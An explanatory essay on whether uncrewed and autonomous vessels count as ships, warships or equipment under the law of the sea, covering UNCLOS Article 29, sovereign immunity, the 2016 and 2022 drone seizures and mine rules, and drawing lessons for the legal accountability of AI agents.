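# When an autonomous agent counts as an accountable unit rather than a tool: what the law on uncrewed ships suggests for AI agents

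## What the law asks of a ship, and why status matters

The law of the sea treats a ship differently from almost any other equipment. A ship has a nationality and a human being in charge of it. It may cross the coastal waters of foreign states without asking permission, and a state can arrest a ship over liabilities from that ship's own voyage. Most of these rules are in UNCLOS, the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Petrig (2021), in *Unmanned offender and enforcer vessels and the multi-dimensional concept of ‘ship’*, points out that they rest on the assumption that every ship has people aboard. Navies and shipping companies now run surface and underwater craft with nobody aboard, and lawyers disagree about whether such an uncrewed craft is a ship, a warship, or equipment belonging to somebody else.

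AI agents raise a similar problem on land. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by acting in the world with little step-by-step human direction. It may place orders or write to strangers on behalf of its deployer, the person or company that puts it to work. When it causes a loss, someone has to decide what the law should treat as the source and whom to pursue. Maritime lawyers have long made such decisions about ships, using fairly explicit tests.

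Because a naval patrol boat is classed as a ship, it can have a nationality, a captain and a right of passage through another state's territorial sea, the belt of water reaching up to 12 nautical miles from that state's coast. A torpedo may carry the same explosive, move under its own power and belong to the same navy, but it can have none of these and has no legal position apart from the state that fires it.

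### Three questions that come apart

Three questions are easy to confuse: which thing the law identifies, who is in charge of it, and who is responsible for what it does. The accountable unit is the thing that the law identifies by name and attaches duties, rights and claims to, though a different party may have to pay.

For a merchant ship, the three answers differ. The unit is the ship. The master is in charge and is responsible for its safe operation. The party that answers for the ship is usually the owner, but in disputes between states it may be the flag state, whose nationality the ship has.

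Idun Maritime Ltd owned the tanker Heroic Idun, OSM Ship Management AS managed it, and it flew the flag of the Marshall Islands (Gunn and Cyrson, *International tribunal case clarifies anti-piracy endorsement powers*, 2026). In August 2022 a naval vessel from Equatorial Guinea intercepted the tanker in waters off São Tomé and Príncipe and threatened to shoot. Equatorial Guinea then held the ship and crew for 92 days. According to *The M/T “Heroic Idun” (No. 2) Case* (2026), the press summary from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), the country's authorities fined the master €2,000,132 through a ministry, and the owners paid the fine eleven days later. In May 2026 a special chamber of the tribunal held the seizure unlawful and ordered Equatorial Guinea to compensate the Marshall Islands, the ship's flag state.

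The award covered the fine and more than $12 million in other losses, including $5.9 million for loss of hire and $4,186,000 for non-material harm to the detained crew. The Marshall Islands had not suffered either of these losses itself, but it could claim for both under a principle that the tribunal set out in 1999, in a case about a tanker called the Saiga. *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping*, by the tribunal's president, Heidar (2026), recounts the case. Guinea objected that a flag state could not seek redress for crew members who were not its nationals. The tribunal answered that UNCLOS considers a ship “as a unit”, and that the ship, everything on it and “every person involved or interested in its operations” count as one entity linked to the flag state. It reasoned that crews are multinational and change often, and that many parties may have an interest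 in a single cargo, so making each of them seek protection from a home government would cause undue hardship.

An accountable unit gives an outsider one thing to name before anyone has sorted out the contracts behind it. That is probably the best short explanation of why lawyers use the concept.

Who is responsible also depends on the type of ship. For a private ship, according to Heidar, the flag state is responsible only for its own failure to take due care over the ships flying its flag, not for the ship's misconduct itself. The rule is much stricter for warships and other government ships on non-commercial service. Under Article 31 of UNCLOS, the flag state bears international responsibility for loss or damage to a coastal state when such a ship breaks the rules on passage or other rules of international law.

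### Article 29, condition by condition

Article 29 of UNCLOS, in Part II (*Territorial Sea and Contiguous Zone*), defines a warship by five conditions, all of which a craft must meet. Ronzitti notes that the article restates a definition from the 1958 Convention on the High Seas.

A warship must first be "a ship". UNCLOS defines neither "ship" nor "vessel" and uses the two words interchangeably. *From technology to law*, an article on the legal status of armed uncrewed craft, finds definitions in other maritime conventions, but they differ. Whether a craft without people aboard can be a ship therefore depends on how each provision is interpreted.

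Next, the ship must belong "to the armed forces of a State". "Belong" could refer to ownership, control or responsibility, and *From technology to law* treats the question as unsettled. The answer would matter to a navy that leases its craft from a contractor.

The ship must also bear “the external marks distinguishing such ships of its nationality”. A naval ensign is the usual example. The marks let others see what the ship is and which state is responsible for it, and a navy can put them on an uncrewed ship.

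The fourth condition is that the ship must be “under the command of an officer duly commissioned by the government” whose name appears in the appropriate service list or its equivalent. UNCLOS does not define command or state where the officer has to be, but it does require a particular human being whom another state could, in principle, look up.

Last, the ship must be “manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline”. Most of the argument about uncrewed craft is over whether “manned” means that the crew must be aboard. Petrig, quoting another scholar, says the command and crew conditions are meant to limit fighting rights at sea to members of the regular armed forces who are responsible to the flag state. A private armed crew should therefore not be able to stop ships in a government's name.

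The definition of a warship does not mention weapons. The U.S. Navy's *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) concludes from this that a warship need not be armed, and adds that it keeps its status even if some of its crew are civilians. A patrol boat is still a warship after all its guns are removed, but a fast boat packed with explosives is not a warship if it has no officer or crew anywhere, however much damage it can do.

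Article 29 also covers each of the three questions. The ship and its marks identify what the law applies to, the officer and the disciplined crew establish who is in charge, and belonging to the armed forces shows which state is answerable for the ship. The drafters could require all of this together because in 1982 the people in charge were aboard the ship.

### What each category brings

Four advantages depend on how lawyers classify a craft, and the rule behind each is different.

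A ship gets its nationality from its flag state, usually through registration. Nationality puts the ship under that state's jurisdiction, which is normally exclusive on the high seas.

The basic right of passage is innocent passage, which Article 17 gives ships of all states through a foreign territorial sea. The passage must be continuous and expeditious and must not prejudice the coastal state's peace, good order or security. Article 19 lists activities that make passage non-innocent, including weapons practice, fishing, survey work and launching any military device. Submarines and other underwater vehicles must travel on the surface and show their flag.

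Sovereign immunity protects a state's ships and property from arrest, search and seizure by other states. A coastal state may in some circumstances board a merchant ship in its territorial sea and make arrests, for instance where a crime on board has consequences ashore. It may also arrest the ship itself over liabilities from the voyage through its waters. But if a warship ignores a request to comply with the rules on passage, Article 30 lets the coastal state require it to leave at once, and any claim for damage goes to the flag state.

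Belligerent rights are rights in war at sea that only warships may exercise. The U.S. Navy's list includes visiting and searching enemy and neutral vessels, capturing them, enforcing a blockade and running convoys. A navy may lawfully fire a torpedo at an enemy frigate whatever the torpedo's legal status, but only a warship may stop a neutral cargo ship and take it into port. *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017) notes that the right of capture belongs to warships alone, and that a blockade generally cannot work in practice without that right.

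| Category | Nationality | Rights of passage | Sovereign immunity | Belligerent rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant ship | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Government ship on non-commercial service | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warship | Yes | Yes, though some states contest the terms | Yes | Yes |
| Equipment or weapon | No | None of its own | Disputed: possible as state property, not through its classification | None of its own; the state may use it as a weapon |

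Many American naval supply ships fall into the second row. They are crewed by civilian mariners and are not warships, but they are still immune from arrest and search. A government that loses the argument over whether its uncrewed craft is a warship may therefore lose only what the last column lists, as long as the craft still counts as a ship.

The main disagreement is over the bottom row. In the U.S. Navy's view, immunity covers all of a state's public property wherever it is, so a small underwater glider has it whether or not it counts as a ship. *From technology to law* says, more cautiously, that a weapon's classification would not ordinarily give it immunity, but that its link to the armed forces or to government service might. Both accounts base immunity at least partly on who the object belongs to and what it is for. Passage is different because Article 17 grants it to ships, so a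 state that sends a weapon alone through a neighbour's territorial sea may be violating the neighbour's sovereignty.

A craft's status also affects how the law treats violence against it. Violence against a warship can amount to an armed attack, which under the United Nations Charter allows the flag state to respond in self-defence. According to *From technology to law*, destroying a weapon would not in itself count as an armed attack, although it might still be an unlawful use of force. Two governments that classify the same craft differently could therefore disagree about whether destroying it was an armed attack.

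### Uncrewed, remotely controlled, autonomous

"Uncrewed" means only that nobody is aboard the ship. "Autonomous" describes whether a human or a machine makes the decisions, and "remotely controlled" means that a human makes them from somewhere else. Newspapers tend to use the three terms interchangeably.

An uncrewed vessel is not necessarily autonomous. Since 2017 Houthi forces in Yemen have attacked shipping in the Red Sea with uncrewed, remotely controlled boats laden with explosives. A person steers each boat, so they are not autonomous in the relevant sense. An autonomous vessel, in turn, may carry people who do not navigate it, such as passengers or weapon operators. It may also look like any other ship. The Finnish car ferry Falco, which entered service in 1993, later received automation equipment and took part in a demonstration of fully autonomous sailing. Petrig observes that from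 the outside nobody could tell it from a conventional ferry.

Autonomy also varies by degree, and Petrig separates its scope, the range of tasks a system can perform alone, from its level, how independently it performs any one of them. A craft might avoid collisions without help but still wait for a human order before firing. Military writers describe the level by the human's role. A person "in the loop" makes the decision, a person "on the loop" watches the machine decide and can veto it, and a person "off the loop" does neither.

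The vocabulary matters because different conditions in Article 29 depend on different facts. A ship with no one aboard may fail the crew condition even if an officer ashore controls every movement, while machine decision-making puts the command condition in doubt even with sailors aboard.

### A status is not a personality

A legal person is an entity that can hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a human being or a company. It can own property, make contracts and go to court. A ship has a name, a nationality and a place in a register, and Article 28 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea refers to liabilities "incurred by the ship itself". These features could suggest that the law of the sea already treats ships as persons of a sort.

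Petrig's reading of UNCLOS gives good reason not to treat the ship itself as a holder of rights. “Ship” in the convention sometimes means movable property, sometimes the flag state, and sometimes the people using the vessel. Under Article 106, a state that seizes a ship for piracy without adequate grounds is liable to the state whose nationality the ship has. Under Article 110, compensation for an unjustified boarding goes to “the ship”. Petrig thinks it arguable that the flag state really holds the right in both cases. The Heroic Idun award fits this reading. The chamber described losses suffered by the ship and the people connected with it, then ordered payment to the Marshall Islands rather than to the tanker, which cannot own money.

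A thing can therefore have a legal status that affects everyone who deals with it, while the rights and debts belong to others. A legislature could give an AI agent this kind of status by giving it an identity in a public register and tying it to a responsible deployer. The agent would own nothing and owe nothing. Making the agent a legal person would be a much larger step, because people could then bring claims against the agent's own assets.

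A thing that has a legal status but is not a person still cannot hold some positions. *From technology to law* considers whether an AI system running a fully autonomous craft could be the commanding officer that Article 29 requires. It could not, because the officer needs a state commission and only persons can be members of the armed forces. Software may steer the ship and may legally be part of it, but the officer named in the service list must be a person.

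## Ship or equipment: when an uncrewed craft has a status of its own

An uncrewed craft has to be a ship before it can be a warship. A ship is an accountable unit in its own right, with a nationality and a right of passage. If the craft is only equipment, the accountable unit is the ship or state that sent it out, and a foreign government with a complaint has to identify that ship or state.

### The two views

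On the broader view, a ship is any craft built and used for navigation, with or without a crew. Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy, in *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles*, defend a version in which the flag state decides whether a craft is a ship. They start from Article 91 of UNCLOS, under which every state fixes the conditions for granting its nationality to ships. They argue that one of those conditions is whether the craft is a ship under that state's own law. UNCLOS would then regulate what states may do with their ships and leave national law to define what a ship is. Other states have to accept the flag state's decision.

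Veal and colleagues argue that UNCLOS can cover uncrewed craft even if nobody negotiating it in 1982 had them in mind. They cite a 2009 judgment of the International Court of Justice about the San Juan River, which runs between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. An 1858 treaty let Costa Rica use the river for "commerce", which then meant mostly trade in goods. The court held that the word now includes tourism, because a generic term in a treaty of indefinite duration takes the meaning it has when someone applies it. "Ship" looks like the same kind of term. Veal and colleagues add that states write in a restriction when they want a maritime convention to cover only some ships, and UNCLOS contains none.

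This reply shows that the meaning of "ship" can expand, but not that it has expanded enough to include a two-metre glider. And if the flag state's choice were final, a government could turn a torpedo into a ship by registering it. The general duty to apply treaties in good faith presumably rules that out, so there must be some limit that national law does not set.

Supporters of the narrower view classify many uncrewed craft as equipment because they are often small, usually carry no people or cargo, and are often launched from a larger vessel. UNCLOS also has terms other than "ship" that could cover them. Article 19 makes passage non-innocent if a ship launches "any military device", and one commentary on the convention counts drones and uncrewed submersibles among such devices. The part of UNCLOS on marine research contrasts "vessel" with "equipment". The narrower view also has a practical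 attraction, because a research ship that releases thirty gliders in another state's waters needs one permission if the gliders are equipment, and perhaps thirty-one if each is a ship.

One version of the narrower view treats armed craft as weapons. *The Unresolved Legal Status of Maritime Drones* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, describes the advantages of this approach. The craft would be grouped with mines and torpedoes, states would have to review their legality as they do for other new weapons, and human operators would clearly remain responsible. But an unarmed survey craft cannot sensibly be classed as a weapon. Surface craft alone range from about one metre to more than 50 metres long, and RSIS recommends that states classify them case by case.

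Some of the disagreement is about method, which Allen (2018), in *Determining the Legal Status of Unmanned Maritime Vehicles*, frames as formalism against functionalism. Formalists start with the treaty and the agreed rules for interpreting or amending it, while functionalists start with what the new craft do and look for a legal category that fits. Allen sides with the formalists and warns that some advocates of uncrewed craft seem ready to bypass the established methods in their hurry to get the craft to sea.

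That warning counts against the argument that a craft must be a ship because it does a ship's work. It has less force against Veal and colleagues, who rely on the treaty's text, its purpose and a court's approach to old words. Formalism does not automatically favour the narrower view either, since UNCLOS contains no definition of a ship that a crewless craft could fail to meet.

### Does Article 94 exclude craft without a crew?

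The best textual argument against crewless ships comes from Article 94(4). The flag state must put every ship under a master and officers with "appropriate qualifications" and ensure that the crew's skills and numbers suit the ship's type and size. RSIS takes this to mean that ships must have crews, which makes it hard to classify a craft with nobody aboard as a ship.

Michael Schmitt and David Goddard make a more cautious version of the argument in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires terms to be read in context, and the context of "ship" includes Article 94 of UNCLOS, which suggests to them that the drafters were thinking of crewed vessels. They also see the opposing argument that UNCLOS is meant to be a comprehensive regime for the sea, so it would be odd if large uncrewed craft fell outside it.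 They think any definite conclusion would be premature.

The reply is that Article 94 does not define a ship, but places duties on flag states for the ships they already have. A lorry with an unlicensed driver is still a lorry, even if the law requires a licensed one. In the same way, Veal and colleagues argue, a flag state that neglects its crewing duties breaks the treaty, but its breach does not automatically entitle other states to deny that the craft is a ship. A tanker also remains a ship after its crew take to the lifeboats.

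New Zealand's practice fits this reply. In a 2020 technical note, its maritime regulator refers to uncrewed craft as ships, accepts that they do not meet some crewing and watchkeeping rules, and lets owners apply for exemptions so that they can register the craft. Those rules apply to ships, so an owner would not need an exemption if the craft were not a ship. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025) describe the note in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, as part of comparing five English-speaking allies.

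The appeal to Article 94 therefore fails as an argument about definition, though it still has some weight as evidence of what the drafters assumed. It also shows that a state that flags an uncrewed craft as a ship takes on every duty in Article 94. If nobody can count as the craft's master, the state is in breach from the day it launches the craft, and other states have a fair complaint even though they cannot call the craft a mere device.

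For now, whether a person ashore can be the master depends on national law. The United States Code defines a master as "the individual having command of a vessel", which could describe a remote controller, while Dutch law appears to require a master to be on board. The number of crew required is also disputed. The main convention on safety at sea requires ships to be "sufficiently and efficiently manned" without setting a minimum. Veal and colleagues think a ship with no crew aboard can probably satisfy that rule if it operates safely, though they concede that, on a literal reading, such a ship is not manned.

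### What courts and conventions count as a ship

The table compares six definitions of a ship used by legislators, judges and treaty drafters. The last column is an estimate of how each would apply to a small underwater glider that carries only its own instruments; it does not report any ruling.

| Definition | Main test | Would a small survey glider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Collision regulations, Rule 3(a) | Water craft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water" | Doubtful |
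| MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships | A vessel of any type operating in the marine environment, including submersibles and platforms | Probably |
| UK Merchant Shipping Act 1995 | Any description of vessel "used in navigation" | Arguable either way |
| United States Code, Title 1 | Water craft used, or capable of use, as a means of transportation on water | Probably not |
| German case law | A floating, hollow vehicle of more than insignificant size, meant to move on water | Probably not |
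| Dutch Civil Code | In principle, any man-made construct designed to float | Probably |

The differences follow from each rule's purpose. Almost anything afloat can leak oil, so the drafters of a pollution treaty have reason to choose a broad definition. The collision regulations govern traffic on the surface, which does not include a submerged glider. Petrig (2023), in *Maritime Security in the Age of Autonomous Ships*, adds that the drafters of the 1988 convention on violence against shipping chose a very broad definition to cover as many targets at sea as possible. She concludes that a single definition in UNCLOS would have been neither possible nor helpful, and that an interpreter has to consider the particular craft and provision together.

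One craft can therefore be a ship under the pollution rules but not under the collision rules. For the same reason, a definition from another treaty cannot settle whether a craft has the right of innocent passage, although lawyers often try to use one this way.

Two United States Supreme Court decisions applying the definition in Title 1 show how a test based on transport works. Stewart v. Dutra Construction (2005) concerned the Super Scoop, a floating platform with a large bucket that was digging a trench for a tunnel under Boston Harbor. It had little propulsion and moved slowly by pulling on its anchors and cables. An engineer who worked on the platform was aboard one of its barges when the two collided, and he fell through a hatch. He could sue under the law protecting seamen only if the platform was a vessel. The lower courts had said it was not, partly because its main purpose was digging.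 The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a craft is a vessel if it is practically capable of maritime transportation, whatever its main purpose and whether or not it is moving at the time.

The court reached the opposite result in Lozman v. Riviera Beach (2013). Fane Lozman lived in a two-storey plywood structure, about 60 feet by 12, that floated in a city marina and could not move itself. The city sued the home itself, in an action in rem, for unpaid dockage fees and trespass, which it could do only if the home was a vessel. The court held that it was not, because a reasonable observer looking at its physical features and activities would not think it was designed to a practical degree for carrying people or things over water.

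Both tests depend on transport, not on whether there is a crew, but transport is an awkward requirement for small uncrewed craft. Veal and colleagues expect some of them to fail under Lozman, and doubt that a survey craft can pass the test by treating its data as cargo. Stewart supports a better argument. The dredge in that case mostly carried its own machinery and the people working it, and a craft that takes a heavy sonar or a rack of missiles across an ocean is also carrying equipment over water. An uncrewed vessel with a cargo hold would pass easily.

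In R v Goodwin, a man riding a jet ski off Weymouth hit another jet ski and badly injured its rider. He was convicted under the Merchant Shipping Act as the master of a ship, but the English Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. Lord Phillips, the Lord Chief Justice, accepted that a vessel can be "used in navigation" without carrying people or goods to a destination. But navigation does involve ordered progress across the water from one place to another, and people ride jet skis for fun without trying to get anywhere.

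The jet ski was not a ship, even though a person aboard had full control of it. An uncrewed survey craft that follows a plotted course for a month comes closer to the English test. Older English cases also suggest that having a crew aboard does not decide whether a craft is a ship. Judges found some uncrewed barges to be ships and others not, depending on how the barge handled and what its owner used it for. In 2002 a Canadian federal court decided that a remotely operated submersible could be a vessel without a crew physically on board.

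Registration practice has moved in this direction too. The United Kingdom registered its first uncrewed ship, built on the hull of a conventional small boat, in November 2017, and registered 23 uncrewed vessels in 2021. Fletcher and colleagues found that the five countries they studied (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) all treat uncrewed craft as ships in at least some situations. The researchers do not think this is yet enough to establish a rule of customary international law, the unwritten law formed by what states do and accept as binding. The sample is narrow because all five are close allies with similar navies and interests.

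Veal and colleagues looked for legislation that would rule out a craft as a ship merely because nobody is aboard and found none. Lack of a crew is therefore a weak reason for denying ship status under the national laws. Small size and lack of carrying capacity are stronger reasons, at least in Germany and the United States. The degree of autonomy should not matter either. If a ship needs no one on board, it is hard to see why its status would change when a computer takes over from the person steering it from shore.

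### Tethers and launching ships

An uncrewed craft is easiest to treat as a ship's equipment when a cable connects the two. The cable may carry the craft's power and instructions, it limits how far the craft can go, and anyone who finds the craft can follow the cable back to the ship. Giving the craft a separate legal identity would add little. A glider that spends months alone at sea is different, because someone who finds it may find no other vessel within a hundred miles.

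Many craft fall in between. A free-swimming craft may stay within a mile of its mother ship and return the same afternoon. Veal and colleagues accept that such a craft resembles an item of the ship's equipment, but they object to letting the place of launch decide its status. A team could release the same model from a frigate one week and from a beach the next, and its legal status would change even though the craft had not. They suggest that research equipment can also be a ship in its own right while it is navigating independently. The launching platform may still help to show who is responsible for the craft, which is a separate question from its legal status.

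The U.S. Navy's handbook takes a similar position. It treats the Navy's boats, landing craft and other small vehicles as immune property of the United States, and their status does not depend on that of the platform that launched them. The German navy's manual is more restrictive. It makes an uncrewed craft's immunity depend on control from a ship that is itself immune, so a craft controlled from shore would need some other basis for protection.

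The American handbook draws a different distinction for rights of passage. A "properly flagged" uncrewed ship has its own right of innocent passage through a foreign territorial sea. An uncrewed system that is not a ship has no such right of its own, but a larger vessel on passage may deploy it if its use complies with the rules governing the larger vessel.

That borrowed right probably allows little in the territorial sea, where launching a military device or doing survey work makes passage non-innocent. There seems to be little that a naval survey glider could lawfully do there. The ship has more freedom in an international strait, because transit passage allows activities incident to its normal mode of travel, and the handbook lists launching and recovering aircraft among those allowed for surface warships. A navy that wants an uncrewed craft to cross a neighbour's territorial sea on its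 own therefore has good reason to flag it as a ship.

### The seizures of 2016 and 2022

On 15 December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel took an underwater glider out of the water about 50 nautical miles off the Philippine coast, where the USNS Bowditch, an American naval survey ship, was operating it. The United States said that the glider collected data such as salinity, water temperature and the speed of sound, called it a "sovereign immune vessel of the United States" and demanded it back. China's defence ministry said its sailors had examined an unidentified device in case it endangered passing ships. China returned the glider five days after taking it.

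The two descriptions supported opposite arguments. If the glider was a vessel on government service, the Chinese sailors had interfered with a foreign state's ship, much as if they had boarded the Bowditch. If it was a stray object, China could defend picking it up as a safety measure. Innocent passage was not at issue, because the glider was well outside any state's territorial sea.

The quick return does not show that China accepted the American description, since a government can return another state's property without agreeing that it is a ship. Nor does the episode show that calling something a device makes it lawful to take, since no court heard the case and China did not keep the glider. Veal and colleagues note that the two governments ended the dispute without resolving its legal issues. Under the Vienna Convention, later practice carries most weight in interpreting a treaty when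 it establishes that the parties agree on what the treaty means, so an exchange in which each side kept to its own word for the object establishes very little. The exchange did publicly commit the United States to the position that a small government glider is an immune vessel, and other states can now cite that position against it when the glider is theirs.

In 2022 Iran seized several Saildrone Explorers, wind-powered surface craft about seven metres long that the US Navy was using to watch the waters around the Arabian Peninsula. In late August a ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guard began towing one in the Gulf and released it after an American patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. A few days later the Iranian navy picked up two more in the Red Sea and released them the next day. The United States called the craft unmanned surface vessels and government property. Iranian state television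 said they had been abandoned in a shipping lane and that the navy had removed them to prevent an accident. According to Fletcher and colleagues, Iran, like China, maintained that it had acted lawfully.

In both years the government that took the craft gave safety as its reason. A government can claim that an uncrewed craft was abandoned even if its operators were watching it by satellite the whole time, which nobody could plausibly say of a patrol boat with sailors on deck. It can make this claim whether or not the craft is legally a ship. The releases in 2022 are no better evidence of legal status than the return in 2016 was. American warships were nearby in both of the 2022 incidents, which may explain Iran's decision to release the craft better than any view of UNCLOS.

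The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* reports that China apparently did not protest when Indonesia seized a Chinese glider, although it does react when Indonesia detains Chinese fishing vessels. China's silence is consistent with the view it took in 2016, that a glider is a device and not a ship. But China may also just have been reluctant to discuss what the glider was doing there.

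### State property that is not a ship

The 2016 argument over the word "vessel" mattered less than it seemed to, because a government can claim immunity for its craft even if they are not ships. UNCLOS gives immunity on the high seas to warships under Article 95, and under Article 96 to ships that a state owns or operates and uses only on government non-commercial service. Both articles apply only to ships. But state property in general also has immunity under customary international law, which applies alongside UNCLOS.

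Schmitt and Goddard describe this principle as well established but poorly understood. They find the American position sound as long as the craft belongs to the state and does only non-commercial work. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, has described a hard core of immunity surrounded by a grey area in which courts and legislatures differ. An oceanographic glider that a government owns and uses for naval work seems to fall well within the core.

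The phrase "sovereign immune vessel" therefore claimed both that the glider was a vessel and that it was immune, and the United States needed only immunity to get it back. The 2022 edition of the U.S. Navy's handbook separates the two claims. The Navy's uncrewed systems are sovereign property and immune "in all cases", but they have the navigational rights of ships only "when flagged as a ship". A state that accepts this distinction need not decide whether a two-metre glider is a ship when the only issue is who may pick it up.

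Property immunity does not give a craft a right to enter foreign waters, and it gives no protection between enemies in wartime, since each side may attack the other's military craft or keep them as booty. Private owners cannot plead state immunity at all. If a foreign navy lifts a survey company's glider out of the high seas and the glider is a ship, its flag state can object because it has exclusive jurisdiction over the ship there, with few exceptions. If the glider is only a device, Veal and colleagues think it unclear whether the same protection applies. Ship status may therefore matter more to a private operator than to a navy whose craft stay outside foreign territorial seas.

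## The case that an uncrewed craft cannot be a warship

An uncrewed craft that qualifies as a ship must also meet the other four conditions of Article 29 to be a warship. A navy can own the craft and paint its marks on the hull. *From technology to law* also accepts that an officer can command it from elsewhere, at least while a person controls or supervises it, because the usual definitions of command do not require the officer to be on board. The obstacle is that a warship must be "manned" by a disciplined crew, and an uncrewed craft has nobody on board.

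On this view, control from shore cannot make an uncrewed craft a warship, even if thirty sailors at consoles steer it, watch its cameras and fire its guns. But a craft that navigates itself could be a warship if it carried a few sailors to work the guns.

Schmitt and Goddard also concluded, in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, that uncrewed craft cannot be warships as the law stands, even if they are ships. They were stricter about command, and thought that remote control stretched even that condition. They wrote that uncrewed craft are at best "manned remotely", which does not meet the crew condition on a plain reading. They added that the criteria might soften in time.

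### Why the law asks for a crew

For centuries, governments at war licensed private shipowners to capture enemy merchant ships and keep a share of the proceeds. These privateers were useful to states with small navies, but their crews profited from violence at sea and had no naval officer over them. The Paris Declaration of 1856 banned the practice, and lawyers then needed a way to tell a state's fighting ships from private ones.

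A government could get around the ban on privateering by taking over a merchant ship, arming it and calling it a warship, without changing anything else. Hague Convention VII of 1907 therefore set conditions for converting merchant ships into warships. The ship had to be under the state's authority and carry external marks, its commander had to hold a commission, and its crew had to be under military discipline. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas combined these conditions into a single definition of a warship, which UNCLOS later adopted almost unchanged.

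The drafters attached the conditions to the ship because the law of naval warfare mostly regulates ships rather than individuals. The ICRC's *The humanity compass* (2025), an article on protecting civilians in naval war, describes the law codified from 1856 onwards as largely based on a vessel's status and the flag it flew. McLaughlin's *Some current (and enduring) challenges* (2025) says the rules on targeting at sea are still "primarily platform-based", and that whether an individual civilian is taking part in the fighting matters much less than it does on land. If a ship's status decides what the people aboard may do, there has to be some assurance about who those people are. The crew condition provided it by linking violence at sea to people whom a state could discipline.

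This history gives the case against uncrewed warships much of its force. A navy cannot court-martial a navigation program. A foreign captain who meets an uncrewed vessel also cannot tell whether naval personnel, a contractor or nobody is controlling it remotely. *From technology to law* holds that a craft run only by contractors or civilians would fail Article 29 in any case, but without sailors on deck, an outsider would have no easy way to find out who was running it.

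The history explains why the crew must be under military discipline, but it may not explain why they must be aboard. A navy can punish a sailor in a control room ashore as easily as one at sea, and probably more easily. Hague Convention VII required military discipline but did not specify where the crew should be, because nobody in 1907 had a reason to raise the question.

### Does "manned" mean with people aboard?

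*From technology to law* claims that Article 29 "explicitly requires the physical presence of a crew". That is too strong, because the article contains no such words. UNCLOS uses "on board" elsewhere when location matters, for instance in its rules on crimes committed on a foreign ship.

Ordinary usage still favours the claim. A manned spacecraft has people in it, and nobody calls a Mars probe manned even though a large team on Earth steers it. Similarly, manning a telephone or a checkpoint means being at it. "Command" has no such link to a place, so it is consistent to let the officer work from shore and still require the crew to be aboard. This seems to be the best argument for the narrow view, and it does not depend on what the drafters thought about privateers.

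The argument is weaker if a court gives weight to the purpose of the crew condition. Suppose two craft of the same design carry the same guns. One has two gunners aboard, who have no say in where it goes. The other has a full naval crew ashore, controlling both its course and its guns. On the narrow view, only the craft with the gunners can be a warship, although disciplined sailors have fuller control of the other. Such a court would find that result hard to defend. It could also treat the meaning of "manned" as having changed with technology, much as the International Court of Justice treated "commerce" in the San Juan River case.

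RSIS offers a different reason for wanting people aboard: the duty to rescue survivors. Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the warring parties to search for shipwrecked and wounded people after an engagement, take them aboard and care for them. Most uncrewed craft have little room for survivors and cannot carry out a search and rescue by themselves. This is a serious humanitarian problem, but it does not determine whether a craft is a warship. The duty falls on the parties to the conflict, who can send another ship, and Article 29 of UNCLOS does not require a warship to have room for survivors.

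The narrow view has the practical advantage of a clear test. Under it, a craft with no one aboard is not a warship, and a government cannot change that by rewriting a manual. *From technology to law* warns that if operational convenience outweighs the treaty's criteria, states will be able to classify their uncrewed craft as they like. It expects the large naval powers to follow the United States, whose naval handbook already says that a warship's crew need not be aboard. It urges other states to declare their own legal positions so that the law does not develop by default to suit the large navies.

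Those other states have interests too. Lowy Institute's *South China Sea's next legal frontier* notes that most of the smaller Southeast Asian claimants, such as Vietnam and Malaysia, have no uncrewed naval craft or only basic prototypes. If a conflict came before they caught up, they might contest the legality of uncrewed warships "simply as a survival strategy". Governments on both sides would then be reading "manned" to suit their fleets, so their practice would be weak evidence of what the word means.

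### The craft as a weapon

If an armed craft is not a warship, *From technology to law* proposes treating it as a means of warfare, the legal term for weapons and weapons systems. The article relies mainly on a comparison with naval mines. Like a mine, an armed uncrewed craft can damage ships or close an area of sea with nobody aboard, and it can drift out of control and remain a danger after the fighting ends. Modern mines have also become more like uncrewed craft. The Turkish Malaman mine can reportedly identify and sort targets and determine when to detonate, and operators can switch such mines on and off remotely.

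The article compares a small boat packed with explosives to a torpedo because both propel themselves towards a chosen ship with an explosive charge. It rejects a comparison with missiles because they are single-use munitions on a fixed trajectory. But torpedoes and contact mines are single-use too, so this reason would also exclude the two comparisons that the article accepts.

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 contains the main treaty rules on mines and torpedoes. Article 1, in the text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, has three prohibitions:

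- Unanchored contact mines are unlawful unless they become harmless within an hour of the person who laid them ceasing to control them.
- Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose.
- Torpedoes must become harmless when they miss.

The article bases a proposal for uncrewed craft on these rules. A craft under human control or supervision should neutralise itself within one hour of its operator losing control or oversight. A fully autonomous craft should do the same after losing contact with its headquarters, and a craft on a one-way attack should do so if it misses its target. The article presents these as rules that states should adopt, not as existing law.

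That caution is justified. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of the treaty and its later history, concludes that the treaty has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. The treaty covers only automatic contact mines, not modern mines that detonate when they sense a ship nearby. The study does find that the treaty has influenced customary law, which is a reason to borrow its principles but does not show that a boat with a satellite link is already subject to the one-hour rule.

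If the craft is a weapon, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also applies. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Schmitt and Goddard explain that reviewers of an uncrewed craft would have to assess the whole system, including how its sensors perform at different depths, temperatures and salinities, and how they connect to the craft's software or to a remote operator. They would have to do this even if the navy already used the same torpedo and trusted the same sensor.

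The review also depends on where the navy plans to use the craft. A system that cannot distinguish a frigate from a ferry might pass if the navy intends to use it only in empty ocean. Sending it into a port with both warships and civilian ships, with orders to attack whatever it finds, would be unlawful.

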